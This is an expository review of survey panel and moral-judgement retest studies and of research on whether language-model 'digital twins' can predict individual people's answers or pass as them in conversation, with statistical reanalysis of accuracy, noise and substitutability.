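In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two accounts of how people's answers change. In the settled account, each person has a fixed tendency, and anything that moves an answer away from it soon wears off. In the updating account, new experience moves an answer from its previous level to a new one, where it stays until something else moves it.

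The two accounts imply different ways of predicting a third answer. If opinions are settled, the first two answers are equally informative, so the best guess uses their average. If people update, the first answer adds nothing to the second. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the second answer's share of the total weight, which would be 0.5 if opinions were completely settled and 1 if people only updated. They used 183 items from General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered three times over four years. Most of the weights were between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of updating. For comparison, the correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 would give a weight of 0.68.

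One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If every change had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people as the ones who had changed for good, but that is too few. Everyone with a lasting change would keep the new answer, and only the others would split evenly. The number of lasting changes that fits is 37, because 37 plus half of the remaining 220 is 147.

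That is still only 1.6% of the sample and about one in seven of those who changed. Even among the 147 people who gave the new answer twice, about three quarters had probably not changed their minds. Many of them may have given an unusual answer the first time.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same items in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They looked at each of the survey's three panels separately and compared the accounts using all three of each person's answers, whereas the earlier method had only tried to predict the last one. The settled account fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and the updating account in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating account fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar. They recommend assuming that a changed answer will not last, unless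 there is evidence that it has.

The exceptions include all six items on gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when many political leaders were also changing their positions. On some other items, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) found strong evidence that people change persistently as they get older, although these changes were small compared with the lasting differences between people.

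A person's answer can change because the subject of the question has changed, even if their views have not. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest updating weight of any item. The weight was 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first and second interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within one presidency. Someone who trusts one president and distrusts the next may have kept the same political views. A simulation can reproduce this change if its developers specify who is in office.

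The remaining changes may still be meaningful. Kiley and Vaisey point out that their data cannot distinguish sincere opinions that soon reverse from measurement error. A panel also usually cannot show which individuals have changed. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) generated artificial panels resembling three real ones, so that they knew who had really changed. They then ranked people by the trend in their answers and picked out the likely changers. Even when they gave the procedure the correct overall amount of change, it identified only 36% to 61% of the true changers. For a question on legalising marijuana, they also found that small shifts in many people fitted the real data as well as large shifts in a few. So if Ruth gives a different answer from last year, chance is the more likely explanation on most questions, but not a certain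 one.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Interviews in the General Social Survey panels are two years apart. Two studies of moral judgement questioned people again within days, so they give a better idea of what can happen in Ruth's fortnight. In each case, participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers were concerned about AI systems that learn people's moral preferences from choices like these, usually after asking only once.

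In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers expected nearly all participants to agree on three of these pairs and to be divided on the other three. For each of the six pairs, they measured stability, the share of the time that a participant made their most frequent choice. Stability is 100% for someone who always chose the same patient and cannot fall below 50%.

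In the first of the two studies, which had 19 people in the analysis, stability was 99.0% to 99.5% on the uncontroversial pairs and 89.7% to 95.3% on the controversial ones. The second study had 52 people and showed the repeated pairs twice per session. Stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed a choice.

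Stability in this sense is higher than the retest rate because it is the score of a model that always predicts the person's usual choice. For the pair with a stability of 85.8%, the average and the spread across participants imply a retest rate of about 79%. Stability also overstates the consistency of people who choose at random, because they will nearly always pick one option more often than the other by chance. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 showings of a pair would average 59% stability.

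Haste and slips do not seem to explain the changes. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. The closeness of the decision mattered more. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used these weights to calculate each patient's priority score. On the controversial pairs, the gap between the two patients' scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with stability. We would expect this from noise around fixed priorities, because a small fluctuation can reverse a close decision but not a clear one.

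To see whether people's priorities had changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. As a control, the researchers fitted models to choices generated from a fixed rule. These models agreed on 88.6%, because 60 choices are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule exactly.

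Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 88.6% to 79.6% as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same question, and a participant with constant priorities who wavered on close decisions would also fall below 88.6%. A fair control would need to vary its answers as much as the participants did. The comparison between different people is also uneven, because it used models built from all of a person's sessions, which contained less estimation error than models of a single session. The gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is therefore probably wider than these six points.

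*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the larger follow-up, examines when answers changed. It covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Participants again judged 60 pairs per session, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone answering by coin toss over three sessions would depart from their usual choice only 34% of the time, so 20% is considerable inconsistency.

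In this study, the models of a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would lower agreement equally at every time gap, so the pattern suggests some real change. But the correlation between time gap and agreement was only −0.12, so time accounted for very little of the variation in agreement.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants by how consistently they judged the repeated pairs and by how well the models of their separate sessions agreed. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together. Noise alone could produce both differences.

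Errors that grow with time are better evidence of change. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable group rose as more choices went by. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. If these people's priorities and noise had stayed the same, the errors would not be expected to rise. However, growing fatigue could also increase errors by making later answers more random.

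The study also reports that this group's weights on the features shifted strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of the shift. This correlation is much weaker evidence of real change than it appears, because the measure adds up the changes from each session to the next. That total can only grow, even when the weights fluctuate at random around fixed values.

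### Which answer a simulation should match

Suppose Ruth, a participant in such a study, considers all eight facts about each patient in the first session, but by the fifth decides almost entirely by who has waited longer. The more consistent participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues also came to rely more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Perhaps they were tired and took a short cut, in which case a simulation should match their earlier choices. Or perhaps practice taught them what they cared about, and their later choices represent them better. Their choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither, and argue that the answer depends on why the person changed.

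The problem is easier if we only want to predict Ruth's next answer, because we can estimate from the data how much weight to give each past answer. If consecutive answers correlate at 0.6 and answers two sessions apart correlate at 0.5, the best prediction gives the latest answer a weight of 0.47 and the one before it 0.22. This prediction correlates with the next answer at 0.625, compared with 0.60 for the latest answer alone. But a historian who wants to know what Ruth thought in the first session would use her later answers only as evidence about the earlier ones.

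A simulation that makes decisions for Ruth should arguably follow the answer she would give after reflection, rather than automatically following either of her earlier answers. Researchers could show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, since choices alone seldom reveal why someone changed. But Ruth may pick an answer to seem consistent or be swayed by how the researcher presents the conflict, and she may think differently again next month. Researchers therefore need to retest the answer she gives after reflection too.

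Measuring how long people take to decide is no substitute for asking them why their answers changed. In the kidney studies, slower decisions tended to be less stable, probably because hard choices take longer. But a person may also think carefully and find two patients equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person can choose differently on different days while following the same principles. If Ruth did this, a simulation that matched either of her choices would not show that she had no preference. A hospital would need to know that, because the patients do care which of them is chosen.

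### Why choices alone cannot reveal a mistake

Data about Ruth's choices is not enough to decide that one of her answers was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show this for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person with a reward function *R*, which gives the value to the person of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer knows the behaviour, *p*(*R*), but neither *R* nor *p*.

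Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If Ruth gives kidneys to the patients who have waited longest, she may value those choices and be good at getting what she values, value the opposite choices and always do what she values least, or value nothing and choose out of habit. All three accounts predict the same choices, so we cannot tell which is right by observing more of her choices.

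Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Accounts like the three above are about as short as any account of the behaviour can be, whereas a realistic description of someone's wants and biases is longer. Reversing both the wants and the biases in the realistic description also gives an account of nearly the same length. This part of their argument is less formal than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

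They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone else is being irrational. We make one if we treat the choices Ruth makes when tired as errors. We make another if we take her word for which answer she stands by, because what she says is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. This doesn't make her answers harder to predict, since the observer in the argument predicts every choice correctly and still cannot tell which were mistakes.

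## Whether current simulations miss the noise or the person

When a simulation of Ruth mispredicts one of her answers, the cause may be noise in her responses, which no model could have predicted, or something lasting about her that the model got wrong. The Twin-2K-500 data can show how much of the error comes from each, because participants answered some questions twice and many later took part in new studies. Researchers have so far drawn opposite conclusions from these participants and their simulations.

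### One group of people, two conclusions

In *Database Report*, the journal version of their paper, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to about 400 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The model then predicted the same person's answers to 88 other questions, from 16 experiments on biases and a survey about buying 40 products at given prices. Its accuracy was 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for the participants' own retest, so the retest ratio was 0.88. Toubia and colleagues found this result promising and suggested that better methods might improve on it.

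Random guessing gets 59.17% on these questions, which is already 0.72 of the retest accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the simulations had covered 56% of the distance to the retest. The remaining gap is easy to overlook if the retest is mistaken for a maximum. McKendrick, in *We'll Soon Find Out if Digital Twins Can Replace Humans*, quotes someone describing plans for twins of 2,000 people as saying "we cannot really predict more than 80% of your behavior", a standard that would leave little to improve. Toubia and colleagues reported in the preprint that eleven combinations of model, prompt and data format all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%, and that fine-tuning a model on 500 participants gave 69.6%.

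Some of the misses were clearly not noise. In one question, people could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of participants refused it on both occasions, compared with 4% of the simulations. In another, 98.8% of the simulations but only about 10% of participants gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations. Noise in individual answers largely cancels out across 2,000 people, so it cannot produce gaps of this size.

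*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the team's mega-study, tested the simulations on entirely new questions. From the same pool, 1,784 people took part in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The researchers varied how much they told the model about each person.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
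|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving it no personal information, and the difference from giving it only demographic facts could be due to chance. The correlation improved more but stayed low. It was above zero even without personal information, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the version. Part of the 0.197 correlation may therefore reflect differences between question versions rather than between people.

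The simulations' average answers were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations per outcome. The researchers estimate that averaging the answers of only ten people would come about as close.

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the news release for the study in *Science Advances*, describes the twins as closer to generic personas than to the people they represent. The twins' answers differed by an average of 25.2% of the scale from the person's own answers, and by 17.5% from those of the model with no personal information.

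A person's noise keeps even a perfect simulation at some distance from their answers, which complicates this comparison. Suppose the generic model always gives the average answer. If people's answers have a reliability of 0.61, as on the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, a perfect simulation would typically be 1.26 times as far from the generic answer as from its own person's. If reliability were below one half, the perfect simulation would be closer to the generic answer than to its person's. The real simulations were only 0.69 times as far from the generic answer as from their own person's, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result unless people's answers to the new questions were much less reliable. Participants answered those questions only once, so the reliability of their answers can't be checked.

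### How far the average answer gets

Ahn and colleagues explain how the same simulations can score both very well and very badly. They recalculated the original Twin-2K-500 scores and added the item-mean baseline, which contains no information about the individual. The retest scored 81.63%, the baseline 75.56% and the simulation 72.65%. The baseline reached 92.6% of the retest score and the simulation 89.0%.

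Predicting the average for everyone gives high accuracy but no correlation across people. A simulation that mostly predicts the average will therefore do well on Toubia and colleagues' accuracy score and badly on the correlation that Peng and colleagues emphasise.

Reporting accuracy instead of error also makes the three results look closer than they are. The average error was 18.4 points for the retest, 24.4 for the baseline and 27.4 for the simulation. So the simulation's error was about 50% larger than the participants' own, even though its retest ratio was 0.89.

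The baseline also beat the simulations by 1.1 to 1.9 points in the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. These were the new studies by Peng and colleagues, a political survey simulated with the older model GPT-3, and a collection of social science experiments simulated with a model fine-tuned on similar experiments. The baseline has an advantage over the simulations because it uses other people's answers to the question being predicted. It is a fair test of whether a score demonstrates individual fidelity, but it cannot predict answers to a new question that no one has answered yet.

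### Splitting the deviations

To find out what the simulations miss, Ahn and colleagues split each deviation from the average into a stable part and noise, then split the stable part again. Suppose Ruth's support for public libraries is 25 points above average on a 100-point scale, and 15 points above average a month later. If her stable part is +20, the remaining +5 and −5 are noise.

If Ruth's answers are 4 points above average across all questions, perhaps because she tends to agree with things, 4 of the 20 points are general. The other 16 reflect how she feels about libraries in particular.

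With 2,057 people and 49 questions, the researchers could estimate how much each part varies. The general part is what each person's average deviation has in common across the two occasions, and the question-specific part is the remaining stable deviation.

The table gives each part's share of the variance in deviations. It also shows how much of each part the participant's own earlier answer predicted, and how much the simulation predicted without access to that answer.

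| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

An earlier answer recovers only 58% of the question-specific part because that answer is also noisy. The general part is easier to recover, since averaging over many questions removes most of the noise, but it is small. People in these data differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and the simulation captured about a tenth of that variation.

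Overall, the simulation explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, a correlation of 0.23. Without information about the day, a predictor could explain at most the stable 61.2%, a correlation of 0.78. Of the 94.7% that the simulation left unexplained, 55.9 points were stable and 38.8 were noise, so more of the shortfall came from missing the person than from noise.

This split depends on the retest. If participants remembered some of their earlier answers, the estimated stable share of 61.2% is too high. If the true share were 40%, noise would account for most of what the simulation missed, but the simulation would still have explained only 13% of the stable part. If some participants really changed their opinions between the two occasions, that would make the true stable share larger than 61.2%.

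A stronger objection is that much of the question-specific part may be unpredictable without an earlier answer to the same question. Ruth may love libraries because of one librarian she knew as a child, and nothing in 400 answers about her personality and finances would reveal that. Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a weighted sum that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise, to test how much predictive information the records contain. They fitted it to some participants' records and answers, then tested it on the rest. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, about three times as much as the simulation. For the studies by Peng and colleagues, it explained 9.00%, compared with 4.44% for the best simulation.

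The comparison shows that the records contain information about these answers that the language model failed to use. It doesn't show that a better model could have reached 15% from the records alone, because the regression learned from other people's answers and the language model did not. Even 15.35% is only a quarter of the stable part. Predicting the rest may require better methods or information that isn't in the records.

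### Why personal information can make predictions worse

A simulation with information about Ruth can do worse than one with none, even though the information is real. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions for the new studies to other participants 10,000 times, they never explained more than 0.036% of the variance, compared with 4.44% when paired correctly.

One reason is that the simulations differ from each other by more than their information justifies. Measure the simulated deviations in units where people's own deviations have a standard deviation of 1. If the simulated ones have a standard deviation of *k* and a correlation of *r* with the real ones, and the simulated averages are correct, the mean squared error is

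1 − 2*rk* + *k*².

The item-mean baseline has *k* = 0 and an error of 1. In Twin-2K-500, *k* was typically about 0.58 and *r* was 0.23, which gives an error of 1.07, so the personal details in the predictions made them slightly worse than the baseline. Shrinking every simulated deviation to 40% of its size would reduce the error to 0.95, slightly better than the baseline. A researcher with enough human answers to estimate *r* and *k* could make this correction.

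Peng and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes, and they suggest how closely the spread matches as one test of better simulations. But by the formula, if the spread matched (*k* = 1) while *r* stayed at 0.23, the error would rise to 1.54. When a simulation's prediction for Ruth is uncertain, its best guess should stay near the average, and it should show the uncertainty by giving probabilities or by varying its answers between runs.

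Fine-tuning has widened the spread of a model's answers without improving its predictions. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. On the new studies, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as it had before fine-tuning.

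### Simulations closer to their own person than to a generic one

The latest version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, is more encouraging. The researchers compared simulations of 200 participants with the real people and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations given demographic facts matched the generic one on 75% of General Social Survey questions and the real person on 61%. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the real person more often than the generic simulation, at 73% versus 64%. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

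These simulations also did much better than predicting the most common answer for everyone, which is the equivalent of the item-mean baseline for exact agreement. That baseline matched 59.3% of answers. The combined simulations matched 72.8%, two thirds of the way from the baseline to the retest rate.

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated samples. The table compares simulations given only demographic facts with those given interviews and surveys. The last column shows the share of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people that the additional information closed.

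| Measure | Demographic facts | Interviews and surveys | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in steps on the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Typical strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
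| Share of variance along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Typical strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Shift toward the most profitable choice in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The additional information closed about half the gap or more on seven of the eight measures. But the table compares the simulations with people's real answers, which include noise, and some of the remaining gaps are what we would expect from a simulation that leaves that noise out. On questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. A perfect simulation that always gave the stable part of each person's answers would have a spread √0.76, or 0.87, times that of the real answers, the same as the combined simulations had.

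Noise also weakens correlations between questions. With a reliability of 0.76, a typical correlation of 0.12 between people's answers implies a correlation of about 0.16 between the stable parts of those answers. Measured against 0.16 instead of 0.12, the combined simulations closed about 75% of the gap rather than 60%. A simulated sample would still need added noise to look like real survey data, but the lack of noise doesn't show that the simulations misrepresent anyone.

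The simulations still exaggerated the experimental effects by a factor of about five, and random noise in people's answers would not normally shrink an effect that much. In the economic games, information about the individual did not change how far the simulations leaned toward the most profitable choice.

A retest also helps interpret what Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Their simulations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. The model may represent those groups better, but other groups may also answer less consistently, which would make them harder for any model to predict. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in participants' retest rates was 3.5 points by education and 3.9 by income. The combined simulations had smaller gaps in accuracy, at 2.7 and 2.6 points. Simulations given only demographic facts had a gap of 6.9 points by education,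 more than the participants' own inconsistency can account for.

### Questions, personal data and models

The two lines of research ask different questions, collect different information and use different models. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues also completed personality questionnaires and played economic games, which makes it possible to look at the questions separately. The last three rows of the table come from the same people, kinds of information and model.

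| Test | Same prediction for everyone | Simulation | Retest | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, accuracy | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% | −48% |
| General Social Survey, exact agreement | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Personality scores, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | −14% |

In the economic games, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice, much as in Twin-2K-500. So the kind of question matters a lot, even with two hours of interview and a recent model. Many questions in Twin-2K-500 and the new studies resemble the games because they ask for a reaction to an unfamiliar situation, such as a bet or a surgeon's decision. The General Social Survey mostly asks about settled matters like religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in interviews.

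Personal information seems to help when it bears on the question. In Twin-2K-500, the records include party and ideology, and ten of the repeated questions asked whether participants supported particular policies. Ahn and colleagues found that the simulation recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part of people's answers on these ten, but less than 1% on the 29 questions outside this policy task. This part made up a similar share of people's answers in both groups, so there was about as much to recover in each.

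Zhang and Ma varied the information they supplied when simulating answers to a personality questionnaire. The records most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the records together, while demographic facts alone worked much worse. The amount of information matters less than the kind. Park and colleagues report that removing a random 80% of each interview lowered the score of the interview simulations only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and Peng and colleagues got similar results from a summary a tenth as long as the full record.

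Relevant information about a person can also reveal the answers a model is supposed to predict. Peng and colleagues object that the earlier interview results were hard to evaluate without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since removed questions that overlapped substantially. They estimate that participants still gave away the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

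Answers given away in the interviews can't have raised the score by much. If the interview simulations got all of those questions right and would otherwise have matched 59.3% of them, the gain would be about 4 points. Interviews alone raised the score by 10 points over guessing the most common answer, so at least 6 points must come from inference. Using what Ruth has said is fine if the purpose is to predict her, but the overlap matters for judging how well the result would carry over to subjects that never came up.

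The choice of model appears to explain less. When Park and colleagues gave the interviews and surveys to Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, it matched 69.0% of answers without fine-tuning, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Ma tried several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, and their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on GPT-4.1-mini. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 group-level effects in the experiments, compared with about half in the original simulations, but it was no better at predicting individuals.

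None of these studies gave the Twin-2K-500 records to Claude Opus 5.5, so a stronger model might find more in them. In the study by Park and colleagues, Opus matched about as many answers as a conventional machine-learning method that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions (72.8% and 72.6%), so it apparently used most of what such a method could find. In Twin-2K-500, the ridge regression explained three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini did, and some of that difference may be due to the model.

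Fine-tuning helps mainly on questions included in the training. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% by training Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the test questions. For the collection of social science experiments, Ahn and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on 170 studies explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those studies but only 0.73% in 40 others, compared with 1.77% for an untuned model in the same 40.

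### Whether simulations can replace some of the participants

A simulation that recovers only part of a person might still save researchers some work. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* examines statistical substitutability, or how many human answers simulations could replace without making a study's result less precise.

Suppose a company has product ratings from 900 people, along with simulations of those 900 and of many thousands of others. It can average the simulated ratings, then correct that average by the average difference between real and simulated ratings among the 900. The correction removes any error that the simulations share. The additional simulations can make the estimate more precise, but only if they predict who will rate the product higher than others.

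With an unlimited supply of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls by at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. The number of people needed to match a survey of 1,000 is therefore

1,000 × (1 − ρ²).

To make up for 100 missing people out of 1,000, the correlation ρ must be at least 0.316. In an experiment, ρ has to be calculated among people in the same condition, because the difference between conditions is what the researchers want to measure. Across 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the highest such correlation was 0.26, which would reduce the number of people needed from 1,000 to about 932. The median was 0.028, which would reduce it by less than one person.

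Noise limits these savings but is not the main obstacle. If the experiments are as reliable as the 49 repeated questions, a perfect simulation would have a correlation of 0.78 and reduce the number of people needed to about 390. Single reactions to an experiment may well be less reliable, but even with a reliability of 0.3, a perfect simulation would reduce the number to 700.

In practice, researchers also have to estimate ρ from the answers they have. The paper tested this by hiding a tenth of the human answers in each experiment, 500 times, and the simulations never made up for the loss. In smaller studies, with 114 of a planned 128 people, the simulations appeared strong enough to do so in 17.8% of attempts for the best experiment. These successes were mostly luck, since a small sample will sometimes show a correlation above the true one. The average reduction in variance in those cases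 was 2.9%, while replacing the missing 14 people would have required a reduction of about 11%.

The paper's next test used a more favourable subject, one where a participant's party was directly relevant. Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. Newer models were better at reproducing the average gaps between the parties, but not always at predicting individuals. The correlation fell from 0.195 with Qwen3.5 to 0.187 with Qwen3.8. At best, the simulations reduced the variance by 6.9%.

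Correcting the averages with 500 human answers reduced the typical error of GPT-4.1-mini's estimates from 47 points to 3.5. A company can use this correction to remove a bias that its simulations share, but not to identify which customers differ from the average.

The interview simulations would do better on the attitudes where they are strongest. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers, which would reduce the number of people the company needs to survey from 1,000 to about 590. The 0.64 is optimistic because it estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, and the answers people tick would correlate less. The company would also need long interviews with many people it never surveys. Park and colleagues paid $60 per participant for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so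 for a single short questionnaire it would be cheaper to survey the other 410 people. The simulations would save money only if researchers could reuse the same interviews for many later surveys.

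## Whether people can tell a person from a model in conversation

Ruth's survey answers are easy to compare with her simulation's because both answer the same questions. A conversation has no fixed set of questions, and each reply depends on what came before. If a friend chats with Ruth about holidays on Monday and again two weeks later, she will use different words, tell different stories and leave out what the friend already knows. Counting identical replies would give her a retest rate near zero, even if the friend never doubted that Ruth was writing.

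Conversation also carries several kinds of information about a person at once. Ruth's style shows in her spelling, her jokes and the length of her messages. Her memory shows in what she mentions about her past, and her opinions show in what she accepts or argues with. A simulation can get any of these right while getting the others wrong.

Two separate conversations by the same person can take the place of a retest. Judges read one conversation they know is Ruth's and another that may be hers or the simulation's, then say whether Ruth took part in both. When both conversations are Ruth's, the share of pairs that judges accept as hers corresponds to her retest rate. Both conversations should be with the same partner, or at least a similar one, because people write differently to different people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested early versions of a simulation of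 a member of the research team. A version that drew only on his family messages was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty.

### The Dennett experiment

A well-known early experiment used single answers instead of conversations. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Judges then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

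The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his own answer 51% of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did so 48% of the time. A group of 98 ordinary participants averaged 1.20 correct answers out of 5, or 24%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

Under a standard model of such choices, someone who scores 51% with five options would score about 77% with two. The model assumes that the judge forms an impression, with some random error, of how much each answer sounds like Dennett, and picks the one that sounds most like him. The experts could therefore often identify Dennett's answer, though superficial cues may have helped them. Dennett answered each question only once, so we don't know how reliably the experts would have recognised a second answer from him.

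### Judgments by people who know the person

A model can pass for a human more easily than for a particular person. UC San Diego describes experiments in which people often could not tell advanced language models from humans, although the models did much worse without instructions to adopt a persona. Wellyanto and colleagues note that GPT-4.5, when given such instructions, passed as human in 73% of games.

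In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 people and recruited 114 of their friends, relatives and other acquaintances. Each participant chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a simulation, then said which it was. The best simulation, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a searchable memory of their past, passed as the person 44% of the time. The best model without fine-tuning, which had the same kind of memory and a sample of the person's chats, passed 25% of the time.

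Acquaintances accepted the real people as themselves in only 71% of chats and took them for an AI in the rest. A perfect simulation would have done no better, so the best simulation's 44% should be compared with 71% rather than 100%. This baseline resembles the same-person control, but the judges had no second conversation to compare, and they were deciding between a human and an AI. They may have detected signs of AI writing in general rather than differences from that particular person.

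Some of those signs won't last. Questions about recent events, such as the latest Super Bowl half-time show, reliably exposed the simulations because the models had no access to news. A simulation that can search the web could answer them without being any more like the person. Participants who often texted the real person were better judges, and even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted them.

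In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked friends and strangers to rank a volunteer's real replies to 60 prompts alongside replies from five simulations. The researchers built the simulations from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, using a small Qwen model. The seven friends, who had all been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, put the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, ranked one of the simulations significantly above the real replies. With one volunteer and so few judges, the exact figures may not carry over to other people, but the difference between the groups shows how much the result depends on who judges.

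The study by Wellyanto and colleagues comes closest to ordinary conversation. Friends chatted for up to ten minutes with two players at once, a target and an impersonator, about an imaginary emergency such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A simulation of one team member used Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on 434,085 messages he had sent or received, his personality test and a short autobiography. Judges chose the simulation over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the man himself over the simulation in 13 of 20.

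Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% interval for the 13 out of 20 runs from 43% to 82%, so judges may do no better than guessing, or may recognise him four times out of five. A test would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 65% from guessing. The real man was also at a disadvantage, because he had to keep up two chats at once while each copy of the simulation had only one.

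These judges did not know that an AI was involved, and when asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Shi and colleagues' participants did know, which may have made them better at spotting simulations and more inclined to reject real people. Employees at a company where Choudhury (2024) tested imitations of the chief executive correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They found answers less helpful when they believed an AI had written them, whether or not it had.

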